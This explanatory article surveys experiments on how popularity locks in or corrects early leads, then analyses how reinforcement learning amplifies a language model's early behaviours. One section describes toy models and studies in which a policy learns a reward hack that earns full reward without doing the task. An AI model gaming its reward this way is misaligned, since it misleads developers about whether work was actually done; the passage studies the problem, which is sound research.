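The songs that kept their false positions may have been locked in, or they may have been drifting back too slowly to notice before the site closed. Their final counts fit both explanations, and researchers have since reanalysed the downloads to tell them apart. The evidence for the inversion also overlaps with the evidence for the replication. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, the guide to the published data, counts 27,267 participants in all four experiments, 2,211 fewer than the sum of the separate samples. Those 2,211 people were probably counted in both of the later experiments because they visited before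 the reversal.

### Giving success away at random

The Music Lab gave its visitors free songs and little reason to care about the outcome. On a site where people raise money or build a reputation, they might judge more carefully. Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil tested this on four real websites by handing out early success at random and then watching what other users did. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes most of their results, and a later paper from van de Rijt's group gives the averages for the petitions:

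| Site | What the researchers gave away | Later success of recipients | Later success of the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 unfunded projects | 70% found other donors, with 2.49 further donations on average | 39% found donors, with 1.11 donations on average |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating for some of 305 new reviews | 14.9 further positive ratings after two weeks | 11.4 |
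| Wikipedia | An award for some of 521 highly productive editors | More awards from fellow editors after a month | Noticeably fewer |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures for 100 of 200 new petitions | 2.32 further signatures after two weeks | 1.74, a difference that could be chance |

These totals exclude the gift itself. Healy stresses that arbitrary help made a difference even though all four sites ask their users to find and reward good work.

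However, the gifts did not put bad work ahead of good. The researchers gave the Epinions ratings only to reviews they considered very helpful, and the Wikipedia awards only to editors in the most productive 1%. The trials therefore show that luck can separate people of similar merit. They had no independent condition to measure which projects or reviews users preferred, so they can't show an inferior one beating a better one. They also ended after weeks, although a fundraising campaign with a closing date may not last any longer.

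In another Kickstarter trial, the researchers varied the size of the gift. Without a donation, 32% of projects later attracted at least one donor. With one donation, worth 1% of the funding goal, 74% did. With four such donations from four different people, 87% did, which was not reliably higher than with one. The first donation may matter most because it means a project no longer has zero backers.

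Van de Rijt and his co-authors inferred that cumulative advantage alone may not produce runaway inequality, since larger gifts bring smaller additional benefits. Their measure somewhat exaggerates this decline because it is a percentage, which can't rise above 100, and the three extra donors did halve the share of projects that attracted no one, from 26% to 13%. But however the effect is measured, four times the initial help produced much less than four times the effect.

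### A hundred and fifty signatures for one

The unclear result for petitions led to a larger trial. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality for Change.org. They addressed four tax proposals to each of the 50 US states, arguing for each proposal once on moral grounds and once on economic grounds. Sixty volunteers who supported all the petitions lent their names, so that each petition could start with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures.

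Even 59 signatures were too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions. So a higher count did not improve a petition's position, unlike in the Music Lab's ranked list, and only the number itself could influence people.

| Signatures at the start | Average further signatures, all signers | Average further signatures, without people who signed several petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
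| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Most of the further signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. These people probably didn't consider each petition separately. The differences could be due to chance when they are included, but excluding them leaves a statistically clear, though tiny, effect of about one extra signature for every 150 initial ones.

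The effect looks larger in relative terms, since petitions that started with 59 signatures attracted 72% more independent signers than those that started with 5. But for a petition to keep growing through feedback alone, each new signature would have to lead to about one more. In this experiment each added signature led to less than a hundredth of one on average, so growth from feedback alone would stop almost at once.

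Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that they measured only one of the ways popularity can grow. A successful petition normally also gets a better place on the site, and its signers share it with friends. A friend's example probably counts for more than a stranger's. The trial shows that a signature count alone can have a weak effect, but it doesn't show that online petitions in general are unaffected by early luck.

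### One vote up, one vote down

A website's users might correct undeserved criticism more readily than undeserved praise. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effects of both on a news site where readers vote comments up or down, as on Reddit. They randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or neither. Taylor (2013) considers using both kinds of vote an advance on the Music Lab because it can show whether praise and criticism have different effects.

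A single false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on how culture spreads online, notes that false down-votes attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes. These comments ended up with about the same ratings as comments that had started with no vote.

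Muchnik and his co-authors attributed the difference to readers being more likely to vote on a comment after any early vote, and generally preferring to vote up. If so, this preference offset early downvotes and added to early upvotes without readers detecting that a particular comment's score was wrong. A site whose readers preferred to vote down might show the opposite pattern.

This is the clearest evidence among the field trials that a very small accident can measurably change the final result. But the effect is an average over many comments, so the trial does not show how often a false up-vote put a worse comment above a better one. It also does not show whether more votes would eventually have closed the gap, because readers soon move on from a comment thread.

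### When parties swap sides

People can often see which side of a political issue their own party is on, much as Music Lab participants could see download counts. Michael Macy and colleagues used parallel worlds to study this in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), with 4,581 participants in two experiments. They asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States about issues that the parties had not yet taken sides on, such as whether AI should be used to detect online blackmail. In some worlds people answered alone, and in others they could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

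On some questions, Democrats were in favour and Republicans against in one world, while the reverse was true in another. The first few people to answer set the pattern, and later participants followed their own party. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have attributed the division to the parties' values.

The mechanism differs from the Music Lab's because each group was drawn towards its own members and away from the other party. Two such groups can move far apart even if the population as a whole remains evenly divided. However, the participants answered only once, about subjects most had probably never considered. They didn't have to live with a policy or hear anyone argue against it. Real parties also have leaders, donors and earlier commitments that could pull them back to a particular side. Researchers have since built similar markets and debates in which AI agents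 make the choices.

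## Evidence that popular mistakes correct themselves

Visitors to the Music Lab and Kickstarter were more likely to choose something if other people had already chosen it. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt argues that accidental leads usually don't last, despite this influence. Even when popularity sways many people, a worse option can win a smaller share of new choices than it had of past ones, so its lead shrinks.

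### Six earlier studies

Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies, counting the Music Lab experiments as one. In each, people could see that an option was popular even though it was no better than the alternative, or was worse. For five of the studies, he compared the option's share of earlier choices with its share of the choices people made after seeing them:

| Popular option | Share of earlier choices | Share of later choices |
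|---|---|---|
| Asch: wrong answer, everyone else agrees on it | 100% | 37% |
| Asch: wrong answer, one person dissents | 87.5% | 9% |
| Goeree: wrong urn, large majority | 90% | 77% |
| Goeree: wrong urn, smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter project with four gifts, against one with a single gift | 80% | 66% |
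| Wine that earlier tasters praised, against the same wine with poor ratings | 100% | 66% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, against clean wine | 88% | 17% |

In his conformity experiments of the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after five to eight of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, but people repeated the mistake 37% of the time. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, people repeated the mistake only 9% of the time, although the wrong answer still had a large majority. So if people answered one after another in a long sequence, most would be right even after a unanimous mistake, and the first correct answer would make further mistakes rarer.

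Goeree and colleagues set up a task in which copying made more sense. A computer chose one of two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. Each of 20 or 40 people privately saw a ball from the chosen urn, saw all the earlier guesses, and was paid for correctly guessing which urn it was. According to the theory of information cascades, a rational person who sees several identical guesses should ignore their own ball and copy. Everyone later should do the same, so a wrong guess could spread indefinitely. But people relied on their own ball more than the theory predicts, so their guesses kept adding new information.

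The urn results are less reassuring than Asch's, because 77% is not far below 90%. If the response follows a straight line through the two points in the table, halving the error takes about twenty times as many guesses. Groups of 20 or 40 were large enough to show which way the count was moving, but too small for it to settle.

The petition and Kickstarter comparisons are weaker evidence because the options were about equally good. These trials show a lead shrinking towards an even split, but they cannot show a worse option losing. People could also sign both petitions. Van de Rijt calculated the 52% by comparing the signing rate among people who saw over a million signatures (67%) with the rate among those who saw fewer than 100 (62%).

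### The Music Lab data again

When Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts on their song chart, some songs were still ranked wrongly at the end of the experiment. The reversal had swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. Van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs, the better song then won a larger share of downloads than the false counts gave it. Among the second half of visitors, even the most popular song, which had been moved to the bottom of the list, beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in another. This suggests that the better songs were slowly recovering, although some pairs might have stalled later.

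He also split the downloads in each of the original sixteen influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely the songs' popularity ranks matched their quality ranks in each half. The correlation rose in 15 of the worlds. In experiment 1, which used the random grid, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Independent choosers would have produced about 0.79 with the same number of downloads, so the correction was almost complete. In experiment 2, which used the ranked list, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choosers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports almost no average change in this correlation for AI agents under strong influence in a similar market.

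Part of this improvement may have come from popularity helping people find good songs, rather than from the correction of early mistakes. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors, faced with 48 unknown songs, often missed the best ones because they had no counts to guide them. Later visitors could start with songs that others had liked, although popularity also misled some people.

The correlations concern the order of the songs, whereas Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by differences in market share. Both findings can be true, since the best song might get 10% of downloads in one world and 20% in another while coming first in both. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity often exaggerates differences in quality but disputes that it often reverses them for long.

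### A false lead of 93%

None of these studies ran until the shares stopped changing, so van de Rijt designed a longer one. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and recorded 27,859 choices on seven questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered housewares, wallpaper, modern art, music, imaginary elections between film stars, environmental ideas and a visual puzzle. He used a pilot study to find options that were close in appeal, which gave popularity a better chance of changing the result.

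In the independent condition, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less appealing option, A. In the main condition, people saw a vote count that began with 100 to 138 invented votes for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93% of the starting votes. About 3,457 people then answered each question, adding their real votes to the count.

The first 100 people chose A about half the time. This was more often than people did alone but far below 93%, so the lead shrank and later people had less reason to follow it. B eventually won a majority on all seven questions:

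| Question | Chose A alone | Chose A after seeing the false lead | Chose A when access to B was also limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housewares | 38% | 38% | 42% |
| Wallpaper | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Visual puzzle | 31% | 34% | 41% |
| Modern art | 38% | 40% | 35% |
| Music | 41% | 40% | 43% |
| Elections | 40% | 43% | 54% |
| Environmental ideas | 31% | 36% | 55% |

This is the strongest evidence for self-correction, because the final shares came close to the independent ones despite an extreme false start. But participants earned a dollar whatever they answered, so they had little reason to study the counts for clues. People with something to lose by being wrong might follow a majority more readily.

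### When people cannot freely choose the better option

Van de Rijt assumes that people can find the unpopular option, that its popularity does not affect its value, and that nobody punishes them for choosing it.

The last column of the table shows what can happen when people cannot find it. Each new person saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded another A, so people made a choice only when the two had chosen differently. When A's share was 93%, the two differed only about 13% of the time.

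Let *x* be A's share so far and *p* the chance that someone who sees both options picks A. A's share of new choices is then *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*, which is larger than *x* exactly when *p* is above one half. A can therefore keep a 93% share if just over half of the few people who see both options pick it, instead of 93% of them. A had that majority in two of the seven cases, elections and environmental ideas, and van de Rijt counts both as lock-in. The 54% for elections is so close to one half that it could be due to chance.

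Shops that stock only bestsellers and news media that cover only famous people limit access in much the same way. A ranked list is less restrictive. Songs in neighbouring positions get almost equal attention, so a better song can climb one place at a time.

Network benefits can also keep an inferior option ahead, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, but they do not always. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite experiments by Hossain and Morgan in which people readily moved to a better platform even though each platform was more useful with more users.

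Fear of punishment can make people hide their real opinions. In a later phase of the wine study, participants publicly criticised people whose ratings departed from the group's. People who expect such criticism may praise a wine they dislike, so the visible ratings show agreement that doesn't exist. Tasting the wine then can't correct its reputation, because the tasters don't report what they really thought.

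### Hard questions

Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt later found lasting errors without any of these obstacles. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), people chose between two answers to factual questions, such as which shape was larger or who had painted a picture, and could earn money for being right. Some saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others did not.

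The first experiment used laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). On the questions that most people answered correctly alone, seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate but made majorities less accurate. In the paper's appendix, Frey and van de Rijt list results for 25 such questions in eight sessions. Independent voters produced a correct majority in 179 of the 200 cases, compared with 160 for people who saw earlier votes.

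In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier give a small example of how social influence can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Suppose three groups of three people vote independently, and two people in each group are right. Six of the nine individuals are correct, and so are all three majorities. Now suppose people vote in turn and see earlier votes. Two groups agree unanimously on the right answer, but in the third, a mistaken person votes first and one other person follows. Seven of the nine individuals are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

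Frey and van de Rijt then ran online groups of 100 to see whether more votes would correct such mistakes. Early errors on easy questions eventually disappeared, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no tendency to shrink. These groups were much smaller than those in the 2019 experiment, but the wrong leads they had to overcome were also much smaller, starting from a few real votes instead of more than 100 invented ones.

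In their mathematical model, a popular mistake can persist if the question is hard enough. Suppose that seeing a unanimous count for an answer multiplies the odds of choosing it by 20, compared with seeing an even split. If 30% of people get a question wrong alone, the model has one stable outcome, in which nearly everyone is right. If 40% get it wrong alone, the model also has a second stable outcome, in which only 19% are right.

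The measured influence was weaker than this. On average, a unanimous count multiplied the odds by about 3 among the first 50 people in the large groups and by about 6.5 among the last 50. Influence grew as votes accumulated, perhaps because people trust a majority more when more people have voted. But even a factor of 6.5 is too small to produce a second stable outcome in the model. The lasting errors must have another explanation, such as stronger influence on the hardest questions or a response curve that isn't smooth.

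### Which pairs lock in

Gelastopoulos and colleagues found evidence for an uneven response curve. They reanalysed 57 questions from three experiments: seven from van de Rijt, thirty from Frey and van de Rijt, and the twenty political questions from Macy's study of Democrats and Republicans. For each question, they compared the gap in quality between the options with the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when its popularity passed the halfway mark.

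| | Questions | Inferior option ahead at the end of at least one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Jump larger than the quality gap | 28 | 27 |
| Jump equal to or smaller than the gap | 29 | 5 |

For the political questions, "inferior" means the party less inclined to support a statement ended up supporting it more. This happened on 19 of the 20 questions. Participants could see which party was more in favour but not by how much.

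Van de Rijt's participants saw exact counts, yet there were still jumps of 7 to 23 points on five of his seven questions. The quality gaps were larger than the jumps, so lock-in did not occur. In Frey and van de Rijt's data, the jumps were largest for geometry questions, which required knowledge that many people lacked, and smaller for visual puzzles that people could judge for themselves.

The comparison somewhat overstates how often lock-in occurred, because an inferior option that was ahead when a trial ended might have lost its lead later. Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this for some of the 100-person groups. Still, the difference between 27 of 28 and 5 of 29 is far too large to be explained by such late reversals alone.

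### Correcting towards the wrong answer

Self-correction moves a group towards what people would choose independently, but on a factual question, that choice may be wrong. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, studied this in 60 trials with groups of 20. Everyone first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could change their own. One question was whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives.

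Groups that began with a correct majority became more accurate by 9.3 percentage points on average, while groups that began with a wrong majority became less accurate by 6.3 points. In one group, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%. People who agree with the majority rarely switch, so most changes add to it. People who started with a wrong answer were more likely to change it than those who started with a right one (21% against 13%), but the difference was too small to make groups with a wrong majority more accurate on average.

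A wrong majority can grow without lock-in. If most people would get the question wrong alone, influence has only strengthened a mistake they already shared. The 53% majority is more worrying, because a slightly different group of 20 might have started on the other side.

Unpredictability can help when most people are wrong. Frey and van de Rijt compared 100-person groups on questions that most people answered incorrectly alone. The majority was correct in 9% of groups whose members voted independently and in 30% of groups whose members saw earlier votes. A few early correct answers could start a majority that would not have formed independently.

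In Yang and Grenier's model, if everyone answers alone first and then revises, moderate influence makes a correct majority more likely on easier questions. If people vote in turn, the same influence makes a correct majority less likely, because a mistaken first voter affects everyone who follows.

### What decides whether a mistake lasts

Self-correction is easiest to demonstrate where it is most likely, when one option is much better than the other. Lock-in is most likely in near-ties, where influence is strong compared with the quality gap, but those gaps are too small for researchers to measure reliably and show that the winner is inferior. In matters of taste, an error in a near-tie does little harm, because almost as many people would have chosen the winner anyway. The harm can be greater for factual questions, since people may be evenly divided about a medical treatment that works far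 better than its alternative.

A lead can last when some people don't see both options, even if popularity has only a modest effect on those who do. Correction may also come too late. In van de Rijt's experiment, B probably needed several hundred real votes to overtake A in the displayed count. After 100 votes, A still had more than 70% of the total, so the inferior option would have won on all seven questions if the poll had closed then and included the invented votes.

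## How reinforcement learning amplifies early behaviours within one training run

In van de Rijt's long experiment, the false lead shrank because each new voter had their own preference. Training has no equivalent of these new voters, because the policy draws its next responses from its own current probabilities. Only the reward can correct an accidental lead, and only if it scores the competing behaviours differently.

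### The policy-gradient update

Consider a policy that chooses among a few actions, which could be whole responses to one prompt. Each action *i* has an adjustable score *θ*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*π*ᵢ = exp(*θ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*θ*ⱼ)

If action *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, the policy's average reward is *J* = Σⱼ *π*ⱼ*r*ⱼ. Raising *θ*ᵢ by a tiny amount *ε* adds *επ*ᵢ(1 − *π*ᵢ) to the probability of action *i* and takes *επ*ᵢ*π*ⱼ from each other action *j*. Together these changes raise the average reward by *επ*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*). Policy-gradient training moves each score in proportion to this effect, so with very small steps

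d*θ*ᵢ/d*t* = *π*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*)

The action's advantage is *r*ᵢ − *J*, so each score changes by the action's probability times its advantage. Probability is a factor because training uses only the actions that the policy samples, and the policy samples likely actions more often.

If actions 1 and 2 earn the same reward, they share an advantage *A*. The logarithm of *π*₁/*π*₂ equals *θ*₁ − *θ*₂, which changes at the rate (*π*₁ − *π*₂)*A*. As long as a worse action keeps some probability, *A* is positive, and the more likely of the two actions becomes even more likely relative to the other. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, the leading colour's share stays the same on average.

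### How 60:40 becomes 90:10

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90 for three actions that earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.10, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.90 and −0.10. The scores change at rates of 0.054, 0.036 and −0.090. These rates add up to zero throughout training, so the sum of the scores never changes.

The difference exp(−*θ*₂) − exp(−*θ*₁) also stays constant. The rate of change of exp(−*θ*₁) is −exp(−*θ*₁)*π*₁*A*. Since *π*₁ is exp(*θ*₁) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, this simplifies to −*A* divided by that sum, and the rate of change of exp(−*θ*₂) simplifies to the same expression.

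With these two constants, we can work out the split at any success rate without simulating the training. If *R* is the ratio *π*₁/*π*₂, then (*R* − 1)³(*R* + 1)/*R*² rises in proportion to the odds of success. This gives:

| Success rate | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 2 | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 60:40 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 69:31 |
| 90% | 73% | 17% | 82:18 |
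| 98% | 88% | 10% | 90:10 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% | 97:3 |

Action 2 always earns the full reward, yet its probability peaks at about 18.5% and then falls. With unlimited training it would approach zero.

The split widens most when the model has a lot to learn. If the policy had started with the same 60:40 split but an 80% success rate, the split would have reached only 71:29 by the time the success rate was 98%. A small lead also grows less than a large one. With a starting success rate of 10%, a 51:49 split would end at about 57.5:42.5.

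*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar simulation with three correct answers. The simulation uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The log-ratio between the most common correct answer and the others rose steadily, and it rose faster when the starting probabilities were more uneven. Eventually the policy sampled the rarer answers so seldom that they received almost no updates and could not recover.

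### Chance can pick the leader

Exact gradients would never break a perfect tie between two actions, but real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so chance can break it. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, published toy models of this in 2026. In one, two actions share the highest reward and start equally likely, while a third earns less. Simulated runs from the same start ended with very different mixtures of the two good actions. The mixtures differed more with small batches and large steps than with large batches and small steps, which follow the exact gradient more closely.

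Batch size matters because a small group of samples can easily miss a good action. Suppose there are two good actions, each with a probability of 5%, and the policy samples a group of 16 responses. There is a 51% chance that exactly one of the two appears. If that happens, the update raises that action's score and leaves the other's unchanged, so the next group is more likely to contain the same action. In a group of 256, both would almost certainly appear, though rarely in equal numbers.

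Once chance has made one behaviour more common than another, the average update widens the gap. Two runs that start from the same model can therefore settle on different habits even when their rewards are the same.

### An honest solution and a hack

A behaviour that earns less reward than another can still take an early lead. Geodesic modelled an AI that can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average, or use a hack that always earns 1 without doing the task. A third action earns nothing. The policy learned the hack when the hack and the honest solution started out equally likely, but it learned the honest solution first when the hack started out rare enough.

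This follows from the update rule, under which the honest solution gains on the hack only if it is more than (1 − *J*)/(0.8 − *J*) times as likely. That threshold is about 1.3 when the average reward *J* is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 0.5, and 3 when it is 0.7. It grows without limit as *J* approaches 0.8, because an honest attempt then earns no more than the average reward while the hack still earns more. With enough further training, the policy therefore switches to the hack.

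A good start therefore delays the hack but does not prevent it. With random sampling, even the delay isn't guaranteed, because a few early hacks can be enough for the policy to learn the hack first. Geodesic found that sampled runs sometimes did so even from starting points that were safe under the exact gradient for the same amount of training.

The starting probabilities can greatly affect how long training takes to find the best action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that exact policy-gradient training eventually reaches the highest reward from any start that gives every action some probability. In their example, three actions had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped,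 the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

An early lead like this isn't permanent, but training may end before the action with the highest reward catches up. That helps the developer if the action is a hack, but if it is a better way of doing the task, the developer may never see it.

In language models, the initial rate of hacking poorly predicts how long it takes before a model is hacking most of the time. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point. Changing the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate also changed the timing, even with the same starting model.

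### The update rule matters

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general form of the rule for two actions. The log-ratio of the actions' probabilities grows at the rate *π*₁*A*₁ − *π*₂*A*₂, where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the probabilities and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the advantages. They concluded that training for the highest average reward inevitably concentrates the policy on a few outcomes, whatever the optimisation algorithm or exploration bonus. This conclusion is too strong, because the probabilities in the formula come from one particular way of updating the scores.

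Natural policy gradient, for example, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. For a simple softmax policy, this removes the factor *π*ᵢ, so each action's score changes in proportion to that action's advantage alone. The log-ratio of two actions then grows at the rate *r*₁ − *r*₂, which is zero when their rewards are equal. In the 60:40 example, the policy would reach a 98% success rate with the split unchanged, at probabilities of about 59% and 39%. Random sampling could still shift the split, but the average update would not favour the more likely action.

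Developers can also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. Mei and colleagues note that the optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(*r*/*τ*), where *r* is the action's reward and *τ* is the weight on the bonus. Actions with equal rewards therefore end up equally likely, even if their initial probabilities differed. For example, if three actions had rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and *τ* was 0.25, the first two would each have a probability of 49.5%, and the third about 1%.

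But a language model has far more bad responses than good ones. If there were 10,000 failing responses instead of one, the same bonus would leave the policy failing 99% of the time. The bonus would need a much smaller weight, and would then do less to restore a balance between good responses. A KL penalty would instead pull the good responses back towards their odds in the reference model.

None of these rules exactly describes how a language model is trained. The model's responses all depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Common optimisers also scale the update differently for each weight. We therefore have to look at real models to see whether common behaviours increase their lead over rarer ones.

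### Language models give fewer different answers

The evidence comes mostly from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward only the correct ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as graph colouring. Their checker identifies which solution a model has found, so different wordings of the same solution count as one. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions.

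Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, using three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and ran each combination five times. Average diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the most extreme case, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

This is close to a direct test of the equal-reward case, because every correct solution earned the same reward. The range of solutions narrowed, but the averages don't show how often the solution that was most common at the start remained so. Different models settled on different solutions, so the problems did not determine which solution became most common.

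Commercial models can have a similarly narrow range of answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 harder graph-colouring problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem included only 1.16 different colourings on average. They tested only the finished model, so their results cannot show how much of this narrowness came from reinforcement learning.

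Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, compared how often models solve a problem on one attempt with how often they solve it at least once in many attempts. They trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. Here are the results on Minerva, a separate test set:

| Model | Solved on one attempt, before and after | Solved at least once in 256 attempts, before and after |
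|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8%, 24.0% | 70.7%, 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6%, 29.4% | 66.9%, 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3%, 15.8% | 49.3%, 50.7% |

On Nguyen and colleagues' four test sets, success on one attempt rose in all 12 comparisons, while success over many attempts fell in 10. The trained models became more reliable on many problems but lost some solutions that the original models occasionally found. The researchers trained without a KL penalty, so the results don't show how much a penalty would have limited this loss.

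They also found that the Qwen models changed how they solved problems. The models could either write code or reason in ordinary language. On Minerva, code was more accurate at first, but its use declined steadily during training until ordinary language dominated. Ordinary language had been more accurate on the training problems, so the reward favoured it there, and the models carried the habit over to problems where it worked less well. This differs from amplifying an arbitrary preference, though here too a worse method displaced a better one.

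A similar narrowing occurs when a reward model scores responses to ordinary requests. Tomihari (2026), *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on example answers and then with GRPO. The entropy of the first word or word fragment in its responses fell with every pass through the data, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style.

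Tomihari trained separately on high-reward and low-reward data. After one pass, entropy was 1.5 with the high-reward data and 2.4 with the low-reward data, which suggests that high-reward samples cause much of the decline in entropy. The model also represents different texts in similar ways internally, so reinforcing a word after one prompt tends to make it more likely after others.

Falling entropy alone is weak evidence that training amplifies accidents. A policy should concentrate its probability on better responses if there are any, and here the reward model often scored responses differently. The graph colourings are stronger evidence because every correct colouring earned the same reward.

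### A good behaviour can be too rare to learn

To test the effect of the starting point directly, researchers can change a behaviour's probability before reinforcement learning begins. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this with a line about a box of chocolates from a film. They used supervised fine-tuning to make some models more likely to produce the line, then rewarded all the models only for producing it exactly:

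| Model | Unmodified: before and after training | With a boosted start: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0%, 0% | 42.8%, 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5%, 99.9% | 28.8%, 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5%, 10.0% | 14.0%, 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3%, 0.7% | 8.0%, 92.5% |

The second model, which started at 3.5%, learned the line almost perfectly, whereas the models that started at or below 0.5% mostly failed. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of each model not to produce the line, and none of these versions relearned it. The reward was the same in every case, so the difference came from how often the model happened to produce the line during training.

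Partial credit can help a model overcome this obstacle. When the reward depended on how close the text was to the target, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a competition mathematics problem, another unmodified model improved from 4% to 10% when the reward counted only the final answer, and from 4% to 92% when it also credited intermediate steps. A model that had first learned to avoid the answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it got better at the intermediate steps.

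These experiments show that initial probabilities can determine whether a model learns a better behaviour at all. Only one behaviour earned the full reward, so the experiments don't show the probabilities of two equally rewarded behaviours diverging.

Clay and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, which favour no response on average. Under the update rule, the models should not change on average, because every response has the same expected advantage. In practice they did change, but the random rewards didn't always strengthen existing habits. With 100 mathematics prompts, OLMo 3's responses became slightly more concentrated, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%. With 10,000 varied prompts, its responses became more spread out, and it got worse at every skill tested.

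### Decisive rather than stubborn

If training always favoured familiar behaviour, it should make models slower to abandon a usual method that has stopped working. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this with small language models trained from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open the chest.

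When the lock had a 5% chance of having changed, the best policy was to try the key twice and then switch. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, roughly matching the probability that the lock had changed. Afterwards, they switched 10% of the time after one failure, when it was too early, and 77% after two, when it was worthwhile. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

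This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can overcome a habit when the reward favours another action. It doesn't contradict the result for equally rewarded actions, because here switching at the right time earned more reward.

Learning to switch also depended on the models trying the alternative often enough. When the games they learned from contained a switch in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. Instead, training reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because using the key still earned rewards most of the time.

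Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn by counting how many groups of attempts were likely to contain at least one successful switch. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning, a run with 10 had a one in ten chance, and a run with 80 had a nine in ten chance. With the rarest switch that some runs could learn, one run could succeed while another with the same settings failed.

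When the total number of attempts was fixed, nine out of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. One success is enough to make a group useful, and further successes in the same group add little. A larger batch can reduce the noise between two common behaviours, but dividing the same number of attempts into fewer, larger groups can make a rare behaviour harder to learn.

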